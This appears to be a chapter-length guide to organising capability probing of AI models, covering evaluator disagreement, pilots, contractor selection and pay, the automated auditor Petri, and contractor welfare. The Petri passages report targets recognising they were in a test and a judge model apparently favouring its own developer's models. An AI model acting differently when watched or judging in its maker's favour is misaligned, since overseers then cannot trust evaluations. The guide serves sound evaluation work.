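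A single usability tester can miss many of the faults in a software design. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four video recordings of people using a system. They found 93 problems in total, of which only 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviewed eleven studies, in which the average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. It attributes the disagreement to vague goals, procedures and criteria, all of which a guide can improve, but evaluators disagreed even under a strict procedure.

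More testers find more problems, but results from small groups vary widely. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) drew random groups from 60 people who had tested a system. Some groups of five found 99% of the known problems, while others found only 55%. Every group of ten found at least 80%, and every group of twenty found at least 95%.

The formula for misses is too optimistic if all the contractors work from one guide, because the guide can lead them all away from the capability. Suppose a guide is equally likely to suggest a productive approach, which gives each contractor a 60% chance of success, or a useless one, which gives them no chance. The average chance is still 30%, but there is at least a 50% chance that every contractor misses the capability, no matter how many work on it.

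| What determines each contractor's chance | All five miss | All ten miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 17% | 3% |
| The shared guide gives everyone either 50% or 10% | 31% | 17% |
| The shared guide gives everyone either 60% or 0% | 51% | 50% |

In the last row, hiring five more contractors makes almost no difference because contractors share the variation. The figures in the first row still hold if contractors' chances differ only because of skill and the coordinator hires them at random.

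Using two guides would help more. If two people wrote guides separately, each as likely to be useless as in the last row, and five contractors used each one, the chance that all ten miss would fall from 50% to about 26%. That assumes the writers' mistakes are unrelated, which may be too hopeful. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested a similar assumption, that programs developed independently will fail independently. According to a University of Washington course page, they showed that separately written versions of the same specification often contain similar errors. Two guide writers who have read the same advice about prompting may likewise leave out the same technique.

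Anthropic's project shows that a large group can miss whole kinds of attack. The models had trained partly on Python code, but the researchers saw no attempt to exploit the models' ability to write programs. The researchers had also found successful kinds of attack that didn't appear in the released data. They suggest that more specialists might have tried attacks involving code, and that the instructions could have mentioned them, but they had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity. A report that nobody found a capability should therefore give the number of different guides as well as the number of contractors.

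### Piloting the guide

Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) mostly trusted human judgement more than automated scoring, but the field lacked standards for choosing annotators and designing evaluations. A project can test its own rules in a pilot before relying on them.

Two researchers and four contractors could begin by judging the same 40 transcripts from the meal planner. The coordinator should include some ordinary transcripts and some borderline ones, and record which are which, because too many borderline cases would make agreement look worse than it will be in the main work. The researchers settle their own verdicts first. Everyone works separately, without seeing the model's name or anyone else's answers.

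*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) used a similar arrangement to check labels for models that operate phones. Two professionals judged each output without seeing the other's verdict and passed the cases they found ambiguous to a third expert. The researchers calculated agreement before the third expert's review. The 95% interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.85 for all 198 outputs and 0.57 to 0.91 for the 40 borderline ones. With an interval that wide, a pilot of 40 transcripts can reveal serious confusion but can't show a small improvement.

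Suppose the four contractors give 160 verdicts and 22 of them differ from the researchers'. To help sort the disagreements, the coordinator asks each contractor to point to the line that decided their verdict and the rule they applied, without revealing the researchers' verdicts.

- In 12 cases, the guide is unclear. Some contractors failed a recipe that offered "chopped peanuts, optional", while others passed it because the cook could leave them out. The guide needs a ruling and this recipe as an example.
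- In 7 cases, the work was careless. The contractor sees the peanut butter immediately on a second look. Five of these came from one person at the end of a long session, so shorter sessions may help more than another rule.
- In 3 cases, the transcript is hard to judge. Everyone understood the rule but couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar sauce contained nuts. The guide can provide a reference list or send such cases to someone who knows.

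Not every mistake calls for a new sentence in the guide. Another sentence won't help a contractor who overlooked the first, and a longer guide makes the important rules harder to find. The researchers can also be wrong. If three contractors notice almond flour that both researchers missed, the coordinator should correct the researchers' verdict and ask what else they may have overlooked.

The revised guide then needs to be tested on 40 new transcripts, because contractors may remember the discussion of the old ones and the new rules were written to fit those cases. If the number of differing verdicts falls from 22 to 9, the revision has probably helped. However, several of the original disagreements came from the same few recipes, so much of the drop could be due to the change in recipes. Wan and colleagues followed the same order on a smaller scale, writing their criterion after a pilot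 and finalizing it before they labelled the 1,040 answers.

A pilot should also test the probing itself. Researchers and contractors both probe a familiar model with the same cards. If the researchers bring out a capability and the contractors don't, comparing their transcripts may show a missing follow-up message or a step that the contractors misunderstood. Having everyone judge the same finished transcripts would not reveal this, because they could all judge the failures correctly without realising that a better request would have succeeded.

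The coordinator should decide in advance when to stop revising. One reasonable rule is to stop when a new set of 40 transcripts produces no disagreement that a clearer sentence would have prevented, or after three rounds. If such disagreements remain after the third round, the capability probably needs a narrower definition.

How to update earlier results depends on what changed in the guide. If the new guide only clarifies the success criterion, someone can judge the saved transcripts again so that all the results follow the same rule. If it changes what contractors send to the model, they have to make new attempts, because the old transcripts don't show how the model would have responded to the new messages.

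### When to keep a disagreement

Some disagreements remain because people want different things from a model. Two parents may disagree about whether the same reply from the planner is patient or patronising, and making one follow the other's standard would hide their disagreement. In STAR, too, raters from a targeted group found violations more often than other raters did. In such cases, the record should show how the verdicts split and who gave them. An average can mislead, since the midpoint between the psychiatrists' 4 and 2, for example, would match neither standard.

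The coordinator has to settle other disagreements because the developer needs one answer. If the planner must never suggest nuts to someone with an allergy, the project needs a ruling on whether listing peanuts as optional breaks that rule, even if reasonable people would disagree. Keeping the original verdicts is still useful because the developer can then recalculate the results if the ruling changes.

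Majority voting is especially unsuitable when contractors disagree about whether a model can do something. If each of five contractors has a 30% chance of finding a capability, at least one finds it 83% of the time, but three or more find it only 16% of the time, so a coordinator who follows the majority would usually report the capability as absent. When one contractor reports a success and four report failures, someone should check the successful transcript for guessing, memorised answers and leaked cues, then repeat the method in new conversations. If the success holds up, the four failures show how hard the capability was to find.

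## Who should do the probing, and on what terms

If one contractor finds a capability that four others missed, the coordinator will want more people like that one. Where to look depends on whether it is harder to converse with the model or to judge what it writes, because few people are equally good at both. A dietitian may see at a glance that a meal plan is unsafe for a kidney patient, but give up on the model after one clumsy prompt.

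| Who | Can judge | Tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Visible facts under a written rule | Fluent errors in unfamiliar subjects, and abilities that take practice to bring out | Low per hour, but with several people per verdict |
| Trained long-term contractors | Whether an attempt followed the guide, and whether a failure looks fixable | Subject errors, and faults they have grown used to | Moderate, plus training |
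| Subject experts | Whether a specialised answer is right | Elicitation steps that nobody has taught them | High |
| Automated probers | Many attempts under one explicit rule | Ideas missing from their instructions, and errors they share with the model they test | Low per attempt, plus the time to write instructions and read transcripts |

In *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025), one crowdworker said that work on sensitive AI content paid about $12.50 an hour. ARC offered its contractors $50 an hour in 2022, and some expert red-teamers have earned $2,000 for ten hours. At these rates, sixteen crowdworkers cost as much per hour as one of those experts. Averaging sixteen verdicts removes many of the errors caused by individual carelessness, but not those caused by a gap in knowledge that all sixteen share.

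### Who can judge an answer

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) is one of several studies that had people and language models judge the same answers. In it, 468 workers from the platform Prolific and OpenAI's model o3 assessed 900 answers from AI assistants, with about five workers per answer. The model's scores agreed moderately with the crowd's average (an alpha of 0.58), and more closely than a typical worker's scores agreed with the average of the other workers (0.32). The researchers tended to side with o3 when they reviewed its disagreements with the crowd. This makes o3 a reasonable substitute for one crowdworker on that task, though a verdict that matches the crowd's can still be wrong.

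Models' judgments can also come close to experts' when experts have written down what to look for. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several models marked whether answers to professional questions met each item on an expert-written list. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. Two of the models agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and a third at 0.54. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how models respond to computer break-ins, found even closer agreement. Its model judges and a security expert used the same scoring rules, with scales of up to 2 or 3 points, and their scores differed by 0.15 points on average. But only one expert took part, and another might have scored differently.

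Models did much worse at ranking medical answers. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave them the same head-to-head comparisons as clinical specialists. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which AI system was best, but not on the order of the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, with average correlations of 0.47 and 0.27. Pooling several models' votes gave a correlation of −0.07, no better than ranking at random.

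The kind of judgement probably explains much of the difference. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement with model judges of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured work such as extracting facts from records, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Doctors agreed with each other only slightly better on the harder tasks, at 0.57 to 0.73. An expert's time is therefore best spent writing the success criterion and settling doubtful cases, while contractors or models apply the criterion to the rest.

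A panel of models that agree with each other can't replace the expert. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared 12 models with experts on the quality of replies to hateful posts. In one set of comparisons, the model that agreed most with the experts had an average kappa of 0.11 with them and 0.39 with the other models. A coordinator who saw only the second figure would have greatly overestimated how good the verdicts were.

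Experts also know which situations to try. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people who face prejudice in South Korea because they attended universities outside Seoul, and asked them to get language models to express that prejudice. One participant, a private tutor, built a scenario from what older students had told him about parents who want tutors only from prestigious universities. This advantage should carry over to capability work because it comes from knowing the subject, not from trying to make a model fail. A dietitian might think of a user on warfarin, a blood thinner, who suddenly wants kale every day. The dietitian can write twenty such cases in an afternoon, and trained contractors can take each one through the elicitation levels.

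### Choosing contractors with a trial

A quiz on the guide shows at best that applicants have read it, and may not show even that, because they can paste the guide and the questions into a language model. It also doesn't show whether they will follow the guide. Someone may answer correctly that every attempt needs a new conversation, then continue the old one at attempt seven because the model had almost succeeded.

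A paid trial of two or three hours is a better test. In the judging half, applicants mark transcripts whose verdicts the researchers have already settled. About half the transcripts should be successes, because if 18 of 20 are failures, an applicant who marks every transcript a failure scores 90%. Using more transcripts makes a weak judge less likely to pass. With 20 transcripts and a pass mark of 18, someone who judges 95% of transcripts correctly passes 92% of the time, and someone who judges only 80% correctly passes 21% of the time. With 40 transcripts and a pass mark of 36, the weaker judge passes only 8% of the time.

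For the probing half, applicants test a familiar model on three tasks. The model can do one when asked plainly, can do another only when the request is split into steps, and can't do the third, which is impossible. The impossible task could be a seating plan in which Ana shares a table with Ben, Ben shares a table with Cal, and Ana doesn't share a table with Cal. The results show whether an applicant accepts bad plans or skips elicitation levels.

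The coordinator should give more weight to an applicant's log than to the number of successes, which depends partly on luck. A good log has a line for every attempt and shows that the applicant kept the prepared wording and gave no hints that reveal the answer. Applicants who judge well but probe poorly can still read transcripts. The coordinator should show those who make a few mistakes where they went wrong and let them try new cases, since a long project needs people who improve with correction.

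### An automated prober at work

An automated prober also works from written instructions. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is free software that tests for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users, in conversations between two models. It mainly measures what a model tends to do, but the same procedure can test what a model can do.

A person starts by writing a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to create and what to look for. Anthropic likens this to instructing a human researcher, who needs the key context but not every technical detail. A seed for the meal planner could be:

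> Play a parent planning a week of dinners. Mention a peanut allergy in your first message. Over the next twelve messages, change the budget, the guests and the units. Never mention the allergy again or name an ingredient that contains peanuts. End the conversation when you have a complete plan.

A model called the auditor reads the seed and talks to the target, the model under test. According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, set the system prompt, create imaginary tools and invent their results, roll the conversation back to an earlier point, write the start of the target's answer, and end the conversation. It chooses among these actions as the conversation develops.

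Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 default scales, which users can replace with their own. The judge picks out relevant quotations before it writes a summary. Anthropic found that this order greatly reduced invented details. A person then reads the transcripts with the most interesting scores and revises the seed. Anthropic also recommends reading a representative sample by hand when the subject is new.

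Some of the auditor's powers are risky in a capability test. Writing the start of the target's answer could give away the solution, so the seed should forbid it. Rolling back to just before a mistake is useful for trying a reminder, but the new branch shares its history with the old one, so it shouldn't be logged as an independent attempt. Invented tool results can also mislead. Anthropic warns that the auditor might struggle to imitate complex software or large calculations. If it invents a shop's stock and gets the prices wrong, the planner may miss its budget because of the auditor's error.

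Early versions of the auditor made beginners' mistakes. They asked leading questions, repeated a refused request in almost the same words, pushed the target into behaviour that mattered only if it arose unprompted, or gave up after one setback. Anthropic improved them by reading transcripts and rewriting the instructions, as one would improve a contractor's guide, but said the balance remained imperfect.

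Targets could also detect that they were in a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if the action seems implausible. It also put more concrete background into the seeds, so that the auditor had less to make up. Together, the changes cut the rate at which Claude models output statements that they were being tested by a median of 47%, compared with 37% for the classifier alone and 22% for the new seeds alone. However, the opportunities for bad behaviour now came later and among more ordinary material, and some targets missed them. In a capability test, surrounding a task with realistic clutter may likewise make it harder as well as less conspicuous.

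In May 2026, Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to Anthropic, the new version lets users change the auditor and target separately. An add-on called Dish can run the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use, which would help a developer who needs to know what the finished product can do. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with over 170 seeds, but anyone testing a capability will have to write their own.

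### Replacing contractors or keeping them

Speed is the best argument for replacing contractors with automated probers. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building one experiment by hand, and later recreated it in about 15 minutes with Petri, an automated tool. They had already worked out the design by then, so the comparison overstates the time saved, but the saving is still large. An automated prober can also run a hundred conversations overnight, a task that would bore a person.

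Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, offer the largest comparison of results, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security puzzles hosted by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. But on some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, successful manual users were about five times as fast.

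Those figures don't show that automation would help an average contractor. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write a program to attack a puzzle probably already know more. The groups also differed in persistence, because Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A visitor who tried three prompts and left counted as a manual failure. Only 2% of all submissions succeeded, so submitting more was a considerable advantage in itself.

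*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes the opposite, that people consistently outperform automated methods, but its human testers were competing for $20,000 in prizes. Casual visitors and prize hunters differ so much that neither result predicts what a trained contractor would do in a two-hour session.

The better argument for keeping people is that probing requires ideas. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variations on one a person supplied. Newer models may be better at inventing them, so this is worth testing again before each project. Simulations by Feffer and colleagues suggest that even a fully automated exercise depends on the person who frames it.

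Automated probers also don't write like users. Compared with people in a large collection of real chats, Petri's auditor asked 5.8 times as many questions per message and used the word "curious" 233 times as often, even though it was instructed to write casually. If the planner loses track of an allergy only when a hurried parent writes in fragments, an articulate auditor may never trigger the failure.

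Model auditors can also fail in ways a person wouldn't. As the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. When the same model judged transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 appeared to favour OpenAI's models, which it rated as better behaved than other judges did. A coordinator can reduce this problem by using a judge from a different developer than the target's and comparing a sample of its verdicts with a person's.

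Software should already do most scripted work that has a clear success criterion. For example, a program can send the house-sitter cards in the sample guide, count the words and log the results. Contractors are more useful for running open-ended sessions, judging answers that no program can check, and reading a random sample of the automated prober's transcripts.

### Payment by the hour, the task or the finding

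Hourly pay suits probing well because it gives contractors no financial reason to rush an attempt or leave out a failure. It also gives them no reason to finish early, but a session limit solves that problem.

Paying contractors by the task rewards speed, which is why some of Anthropic's early crowdworkers kept reusing one template. A fixed payment per task is safer when the guide supplies all the cards and software records every message, because contractors then have fewer ways to save effort. They can still skim the answers, so the coordinator has to check their verdicts.

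Paying contractors for each finding rewards only success, but failures are also evidence. Suppose a contractor has a 30% chance of finding a capability in four hours and earns $200 for it. The average pay is $15 an hour, but the contractor has a 70% chance of earning nothing. If the model lacks the capability, nobody can earn anything, so contractors will drop the question early and the developer won't get the long run of failures needed to conclude that the capability is absent. Contractors can also earn the money by luck. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding by accident, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success to report.

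Prizes can nonetheless bring in skills that the project lacks. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, offered $7,500 for getting AI systems to solve 20 security puzzles. They chose the puzzles expecting one of their own systems to solve about half, but it solved 14. Five outside teams entered, and three of them solved 19. If Petrov and Volkov had relied on that one system, they would have underestimated what AI could do. But their other entry, an existing product with a suitable prompt, also solved 19, so they would have learned as much from a second in-house attempt as they did from the prize.

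In a later competition with 62 puzzles, an outside team's system solved 20 and the organisers' best system solved 5. The organisers explain that their software wasn't designed to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the puzzles required. Outsiders are most useful when they don't share such a limitation.

The low price depended on work that someone else had paid for. One team had spent about 500 hours on its system and a second team had spent 17, and each solved 19 puzzles. If those two teams had shared the entire $7,500, they would have averaged less than $15 an hour. Petrov and Volkov invited nine security start-ups and none accepted, although another volunteered. This way of paying remains unusual for flaws in AI as well. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found only five programmes that offered bounties for bias, and noted that organisations may fear bad publicity.

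For most probing projects, the best arrangement is an hourly wage plus a bonus for a finding that someone else reproduces. The bonus should be small enough that a contractor who finds nothing still earns a fair amount. These recommendations follow from the incentives, and a coordinator can test them by paying two similar groups differently and comparing their logs.

### When contractors use language models

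A coordinator who pays for human judgement may get a language model's instead. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted to using them for open-ended questions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures. The similar figures don't show that use has stayed level, because the first is an estimate and the second is self-reported.

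Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. These figures don't show what share of workers used them. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

Twenty-eight of the 44 had noticed a style typical of AI, and 28 had noticed suspiciously fast work. Nine had heard it from the workers, and only five had used automatic detectors. Detectors become much less accurate when someone rewords the text or a person and a model write it together, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection isn't yet feasible for crowdsourced answers.

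Even a fairly good detector of model use can lead to unfair accusations. Suppose it flags 90% of contractors who use a model and 5% of those who don't. If 34% of contractors use one, about one flag in ten is wrong. If only 5% do, about half the flags are wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to look at the work again, but not to withhold pay.

Researchers try to discourage the practice with warnings, attention checks, CAPTCHAs and pages that block copying and pasting. These measures can reduce it but don't eliminate it, and a warning may give people the idea. Blocking pasting also wouldn't work in a project whose contractors have to paste in prepared cards.

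A probing project can limit the damage from contractors' use of chatbots without detecting who uses them. If the messages come from cards and software saves the transcripts, a contractor's chatbot can't change what the target model received. Cases with known answers catch bad verdicts, whether a person or a model produced them. Most of the remaining risk is in open-ended sessions, where contractors who all ask the same chatbot for ideas may send very similar messages. The guide should explain this and state exactly what is allowed, for example "You may use a translator or spelling checker. Do not ask another model what to send or whether an answer is correct." The record form should include a line for any such help, and contractors shouldn't lose pay for filling it in honestly.

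### Exposure to distressing material

Most capability tasks are harmless, but a subject that seems harmless can still hurt someone. A test of whether the planner can count calories may involve requests for 600 calories a day, which could distress a contractor who has had an eating disorder.

Kim and colleagues measured how 20 people felt before and after spending 45 minutes getting models to insult a group they belonged to. Distress and negative emotions rose sharply, distress by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants also came to believe that others viewed their group less positively, though their self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, but 14 said they would have liked more time. A contractor's wish to continue is therefore poor evidence that continuing is safe, and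 the coordinator should set a time limit in advance.

There was no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from the effort of an unfamiliar task. The second measurement came right after the session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted. Ordinary capability work should be much less distressing, since these participants were deliberately provoking attacks on their own identity. On the other hand, the researchers had already excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested they were at particular risk.

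The study's safeguards are suitable for any project that may upset people. Kim and colleagues described the content in the advertisement and again before the session, and promised full pay to anyone who stopped. People trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. After the task, participants rested, with an optional breathing exercise, and then had an interview and debriefing. They could use a free counselling service for a week, and none reported lasting distress.

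Contractors on crowdwork platforms rarely get this much protection. Qian and colleagues interviewed 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform employees about warnings. Workers wanted to know what they would see, but some designers feared that a detailed warning would put people off. Interviewees also understood "sensitive" differently. One designer took it to mean private information about workers, and another thought of the warnings on Netflix. A guide should therefore describe the material instead of using the word. One platform employee suggested also giving the odds of seeing it, such as 1 in 100, which a coordinator can estimate from a pilot.

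A warning isn't enough. One worker didn't realize they couldn't tolerate scenes of injury until they saw one. Another finished a task even after it became stressful, because there was no way to skip the worst parts. Workers asked for at least partial pay when they stopped for such reasons. Full pay is better, because a contractor who needs the money may otherwise carry on.

Setting higher rates for unpleasant work is harder. Several workers suggested $30 to $50, while some designers worried that extra money would attract people who ought to stay away. One proposed not publicising the higher rate, but contractors need that information to decide whether to take the work. It is fairer to state the rate openly and offer harmless work for the same pay, so that contractors can refuse the unpleasant work without losing pay. The interviews show what people want, but not whether a particular warning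 reduces distress or recruitment.

For the calorie-counting task, the guide could include this:

> *What you may see.* Some cards ask for diets with very few calories. In our pilot, about 1 conversation in 20 included remarks about body weight that a reader might find upsetting.
>
> *Your choice.* You can decline this session and do another at the same rate. You can also skip any card or stop at any time, without giving a reason. You will receive full pay, and it will not affect future work.
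>
> *Breaks.* Stop for ten minutes after 45 minutes, even if you feel fine.
>
> *Support.* You can call the coordinator or a counsellor, free of charge, during the session and for a week afterwards: ________

The coordinator should log a skipped card as skipped, because a skip is not evidence about the model, and offer the card to someone who has agreed to see that material. If contractors skip many cards of one kind, the report should include the number skipped, since the success rate then covers only the cards that people were willing to use. Contractors who say a warning was inadequate should get a reply, and the next version of the guide should have a better warning.
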